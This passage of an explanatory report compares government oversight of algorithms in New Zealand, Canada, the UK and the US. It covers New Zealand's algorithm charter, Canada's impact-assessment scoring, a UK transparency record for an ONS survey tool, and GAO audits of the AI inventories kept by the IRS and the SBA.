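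Many agencies also struggled to decide what to rate. Some had hundreds of processes, and it was unclear whether a business rule counted as an algorithm, or whether several rules that worked together counted as a single one. Taylor Fry still advised against a strict definition of an algorithm, because it could leave out something harmful, and suggested providing more examples instead.

Agencies were short of people who could measure bias or arrange effective oversight. Measuring bias is partly technical, but it also requires deciding which kinds of unfairness matter most. Agencies had no obvious place to go for advice on this. They also relied on a small group of experts in Māori data, who often worked unpaid.

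No agency told Taylor Fry that the charter had stifled innovation. But most had only listed and rated their algorithms, and few had begun applying the charter's commitments to particular systems, which probably accounts for most of the cost.

One agency with advanced algorithms had refused to sign because it feared it could not afford to comply. The consultants did not name the agency, but thought it might have overestimated the work. Of the 14 agencies they list as interviewed, only the Customs Service, which uses software to profile passengers and goods, is missing from the current list of 29 signatories.

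The experts also said that individuals had very little chance of recourse against decisions informed by an algorithm. They contrasted this with the UK, where people had used judicial review to challenge facial recognition. This overstates the difference, because New Zealand's courts can also review government decisions, and the Ombudsman investigates complaints about agencies. But there was no equivalent of the Privacy Commissioner for complaints about algorithms.

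### What became of the 24 suggestions

Taylor Fry made 24 suggestions and scored each out of five for importance and for ease. A network for agencies to share their experience scored five for importance and four for ease. A public register of algorithms scored four for importance and two for ease.

An oversight body and a series of non-binding audits were the only suggestions to receive the lowest score for ease. The oversight body scored four for importance and the audits scored three. Of all the suggestions, these two would most clearly have let someone outside an agency check its work.

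Stats NZ began with the easier suggestions. By the end of 2023 it had published a short questionnaire to show whether an algorithm needs a full impact assessment, a longer questionnaire for high-risk algorithms, a user guide and a report template. This answered some of the criticism of the risk matrix, because officials now have to consider specific questions instead of choosing a box on a grid, but they still assess their own systems.

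Stats NZ left oversight and governance to a third phase, which "may include" audits, an oversight body, a register and stronger regulation. It wanted time to work out the benefits and costs. The government has since issued an AI framework that gives public service agencies common principles, and has promised a central AI register by 2027. That would be about six years after Taylor Fry suggested one.

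The Ministry of Social Development has signed the charter, so it has promised to consult people affected by its algorithms. Parliament chose to pass the 2026 law on automated benefit decisions without the stage at which carers could have commented, though the ministry may have consulted them in other ways. The charter makes no one responsible for checking whether it did, and the ministry would face no penalty under the charter if it had not.

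### Who has to follow Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an order from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. The government launched it in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

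The directive covers software that helps officials decide as well as software that decides alone. It applies even if the software only produces a score, a recommendation or a summary of an applicant's file that an official sees while making a decision about that person. A department therefore can't avoid the rules by having someone sign each decision, as it could under a law that restricts only fully automated decisions.

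The directive has other large gaps. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute, so the directive does not cover tax decisions. It also excludes national security systems, although the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department changes them significantly.

The directive also exempts software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. This is sensible for simple calculations, but the exemption might also apply to a program like New Zealand's, which suspends a benefit after a missed deadline. The directive would probably have covered Australia's Robodebt software, because it replaced the judgement of staff who used to examine each mismatch, though a department in a hurry could have described it as a calculation.

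### How the questionnaire works

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials complete a questionnaire for each system, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the total as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level.

Suppose a department wants to use a model that estimates whether people qualify for a housing payment, and gives these answers.

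| Risk area | Maximum points | Score in this invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 33 |
| Total | 169 | 98 |

A score of 98 is 58 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III, or high impact. The level determines which requirements the department has to meet. These are some of them, from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

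| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person decides | A person decides |
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Approval before launch | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

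A person would have to make the final decision on each housing payment. But if the department scores at least 80 per cent on the safeguard questions (62 of 77 points), it can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score.

With 61 points for safeguards, the system stays at Level III. With 62, its risk score falls to 98 × 0.85, or 83.3 points, which is 49 per cent of the maximum and puts it at Level II. One extra point, perhaps for a better audit trail, could therefore mean that no official has to see an application before the software refuses it.

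The deduction gives departments a reason to consult people and protect their data, but those safeguards are no substitute for having a person examine a case. Secure data storage, for example, does little to help an applicant whose income is recorded incorrectly.

A more serious problem is that officials who don't know the answer to a question are supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm, but it has the opposite effect for questions about risks. A department that has not found out how its software affects disabled applicants gets a lower risk score than one that looked into it and found a problem.

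Data also accounts for many of the points. A system with the maximum score for its decision and its impact, and no points for anything else, would reach only 60 of 169, or 36 per cent. That would place it at Level II, where the software could decide alone. No real system would score zero in every other area, but a very harmful system could still be rated moderate if its data raised few concerns.

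### Explanation and enforcement in Canada

The directive also requires explanations. For systems with the least impact, the department must publish a general account of how the software reaches common results. For systems with more impact, it must give people a plain-language explanation whenever it refuses them a benefit or service, and tell them how to challenge the decision. This is better for applicants than New Zealand's right to reasons, which applies only if they ask.

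The directive's requirement that a person make the final decision is weaker than it looks, because an official who accepts nearly every score, as clerks in Poland's job centres did, would appear to satisfy it. The directive also requires training for staff at the higher levels, but that may not be enough to stop officials from accepting scores routinely.

Officials complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The second assessment is useful because a system often changes during development. For example, a department might have added new data or decided to automate refusals as well as approvals. Officials then publish the final result, and they have to update it on a regular schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

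Departments also have to publish the outside experts' review, or a summary of it, before launch. This gives readers a second opinion, but according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025), departments choose the reviewers. The 2023 directive also allows a specialist contractor to do the review, and a contractor who hopes for more work from the department may not want to be too critical.

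The Treasury Board's staff oversee compliance and help departments complete their assessments. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can take any measure allowed by the Financial Administration Act. The government has revised the directive several times, most recently in June 2025, when it strengthened testing and monitoring and made senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

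There is little public evidence on how well departments comply. The published assessments provide some, but they don't cover systems that a department should have assessed but didn't. An applicant who is refused may not know that software was involved. Finding such systems requires searching departments' contracts and software and comparing the results with the published list.

### What a UK record tells its readers

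The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. Government policy requires departments to use it, but no statute does. The first part of a record is a short summary for the public, and the second gives details about the people responsible, the decision process, the model and the data.

The record that ONS published for Survey Assist, its tool for asking survey respondents about their jobs, gives the public a contact address for questions and the job title of the official responsible. It also explains how ONS coded answers before, why staff can't phone people later to clarify them, and where to find the tool's source code, which a programmer could examine. Respondents will see a notice when AI has written a question.

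Other parts of the record are less helpful. In one field, ONS answers "No" to whether an external supplier is involved, but further down it states that Google supplies the language model. The "No" may refer only to who built the tool, but someone who read only that field would be misled about who handles the answers.

The scale of use is also unclear. ONS writes that the survey reaches about 90,000 households a year and that about half of them take part in four more rounds, which makes 90,000 + 4 × 45,000 = 270,000 surveys. ONS then multiplies this by four, because there are four rounds a year, to get more than a million. This multiplication is right only if 90,000 is a quarterly figure.

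The record is out of date as well. It describes the tool as not yet in use and names Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model, with a possible move to Gemini 2.0. It gives no accuracy figures and predates the test with 1,000 people that Rzeczpospolita reported. ONS plans to measure how each new version of Google's model affects the results, but a reader would need those measurements to judge whether the tool works.

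These faults matter little for Survey Assist, because its codes do not affect the people who answer the survey. They would be serious in a tool that helps to refuse benefits. A claimant's adviser could waste weeks asking about a model the agency had already replaced.

### The US tax service's inventory

US federal agencies must list all their uses of AI, usually with much less detail on each use than a UK record gives. A presidential order created this duty in December 2020, and Congress made it law two years later. Each agency keeps a full internal inventory and publishes part of it, leaving out sensitive uses and some research.

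In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the AI inventory of the tax service, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Of the 126, 49 were in operation and 77 in development. Many of the tax compliance tools give a return a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official then decides whether to go ahead.

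The IRS classed 65 of the 126 AI tools as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, so the public could learn about 61 at most. Some secrecy about fraud checks is reasonable, but the public can't judge whether an exemption is justified without knowing what it covers. A short public entry giving each tool's general purpose and the number of people it affects would reveal very little.

Even the internal inventory was incomplete. GAO found that 62 entries each had at least one fault. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10 per cent lacked information on whether the tool was active or what stage it had reached. A tool for spotting employees who might misuse IRS systems did not appear in the inventory until June 2025, more than two and a half years after work on it began.

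The inventory also left out some tools. The IRS pays the company ID.me to check taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. Officials responsible for the contract said they did not know the company used AI. The inventory also omitted several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online and build cases. The investigators told GAO that the earlier rules on commercial tools were unclear and listing the tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement.

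How the inventory describes a tool matters as much as whether it lists it. The IRS developed a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose returns for audits based on risk. The inventory had a single entry for all three uses. IRS officials argued that the uses had a similar goal, but GAO wanted separate entries because a model that works for one purpose or group of taxpayers may work badly for another. GAO has the better argument, because a taxpayer picked for a research audit is in a very different position from one audited as a risk.

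Staff cuts made the faults harder to correct. The team that manages the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff in early 2025. It stopped its quality reviews and began accepting entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit, because it preferred partial entries to none. Meanwhile, the IRS planned to use more AI. It suspended central reviews of individual tools in March 2025 and in February 2026 brought back expert review for high-impact tools.

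The inventory could have saved money if staff had used it more. Two units had separately developed tools that analyse the same tax form for possible audits. Officials responsible for one tool said they might have avoided some of the work if they had known about the other sooner.

GAO recommended eight changes, and the IRS agreed to them all. One concerned its existing contracts, thousands of which nobody had checked for AI. The IRS could search them for keywords, but that could miss contracts that describe the result it wants without mentioning AI.

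A random sample would help here, as it does with automated decisions. Suppose the service has 4,000 contracts, and staff phone the suppliers of 200 chosen at random. If six of those contracts use AI that is missing from the inventory, the total number that do is probably around 120. Even a rough estimate would show whether the inventory is nearly complete or far from it.

### The Small Business Administration's missing inventories

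A second report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in May, covers the Small Business Administration (SBA). The agency released its first public AI inventory in March 2026, although the requirement dates from 2020. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* notes that the agency missed the 2026 deadline by about two months.

SBA officials told GAO that they could not tell why the agency had not published earlier inventories, because records were missing and staff had changed. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*, officials believed from 2021 to 2023 that the agency had no AI to report. But GAO found that the agency had several AI uses at various stages before 2025.

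When an agency publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has no AI or has not checked. An agency that believes it has none should publish a statement saying so, signed by an official. The statement would take a few minutes to write, and having to sign it would give the official a reason to check first.

The practical harm at the SBA is probably small for now. The agency paused its use of AI in March 2025 to review its policies, and a year later only seven early projects were exempt from the pause. It agreed with GAO's recommendation to set up procedures for reporting. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require it to do so and to submit a plan within 45 days of enactment.

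Other agencies have had similar problems. An earlier GAO audit found incomplete information in the inventories that agencies submitted for 2022.

### Voluntary promises and enforceable duties

Supporters of voluntary rules can point to how quickly New Zealand's charter worked. Within about 18 months, the police and the Ministry of Justice had published lists of their algorithms without being legally required to, whereas the SBA was legally required to and published nothing for years. Agencies may also be more open about their problems when they don't fear a penalty, and several told Taylor Fry that they did not know how to measure bias.

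Voluntary rules are also easier to adapt. In 2023, the US government required agencies to list every regression model, however simple, but it dropped this requirement in 2024. Changes like this make a legal duty harder to follow and one year's inventory difficult to compare with the next. A charter without a fixed definition avoids that problem, although agencies then disagree about what to include.

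But the charter worked best with agencies that already wanted to improve. It could do nothing about the one that stayed out to avoid the cost, or about a signatory that rated a risky algorithm too low. The evidence for its success is also weaker than it appears, because Taylor Fry relied mainly on interviews, surveys and documents. GAO, by contrast, looked for entries missing from the IRS's AI inventory and found some. If GAO had only asked IRS officials whether the inventory was complete, those who did not know that ID.me used AI might sincerely have said yes.

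The American cases suggest that a legal duty to keep an inventory does little on its own. The duty became useful when auditors with access to staff and internal records compared the inventory with what the agency was doing. The IRS started adding ID.me's tools to its inventory after GAO raised the matter in 2025. GAO cannot force an agency to act, but its findings are public, and Congress can respond with legislation.

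The law gave GAO a clear standard to audit against. An auditor can easily show that an agency has not listed a tool it uses. It would be much harder to show that a New Zealand agency had broken its promise to manage bias, because the charter does not set out how much bias is acceptable or how to measure it. If New Zealand introduces audits, it will need more precise commitments, such as a published error rate for each group affected.

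Enforcement also costs money. After staff cuts, the IRS still had to keep an inventory, but it stopped doing the quality reviews. A government that adopts AI to reduce its workforce can easily lose the people who would check the AI, and a stricter law will not replace them. Some of the savings from automation have to pay for assessments and audits.

Voluntary rules are probably adequate for tools that summarise meetings or code survey answers, and stricter ones would take staff time away from riskier systems. For software that can refuse or stop someone's payment, the evidence favours a legal duty to assess the system and list it publicly, with an auditor who can search for unlisted systems. The auditor should also be able to change an agency's risk rating, because an agency could otherwise avoid the stricter rules by giving its own software a low rating.
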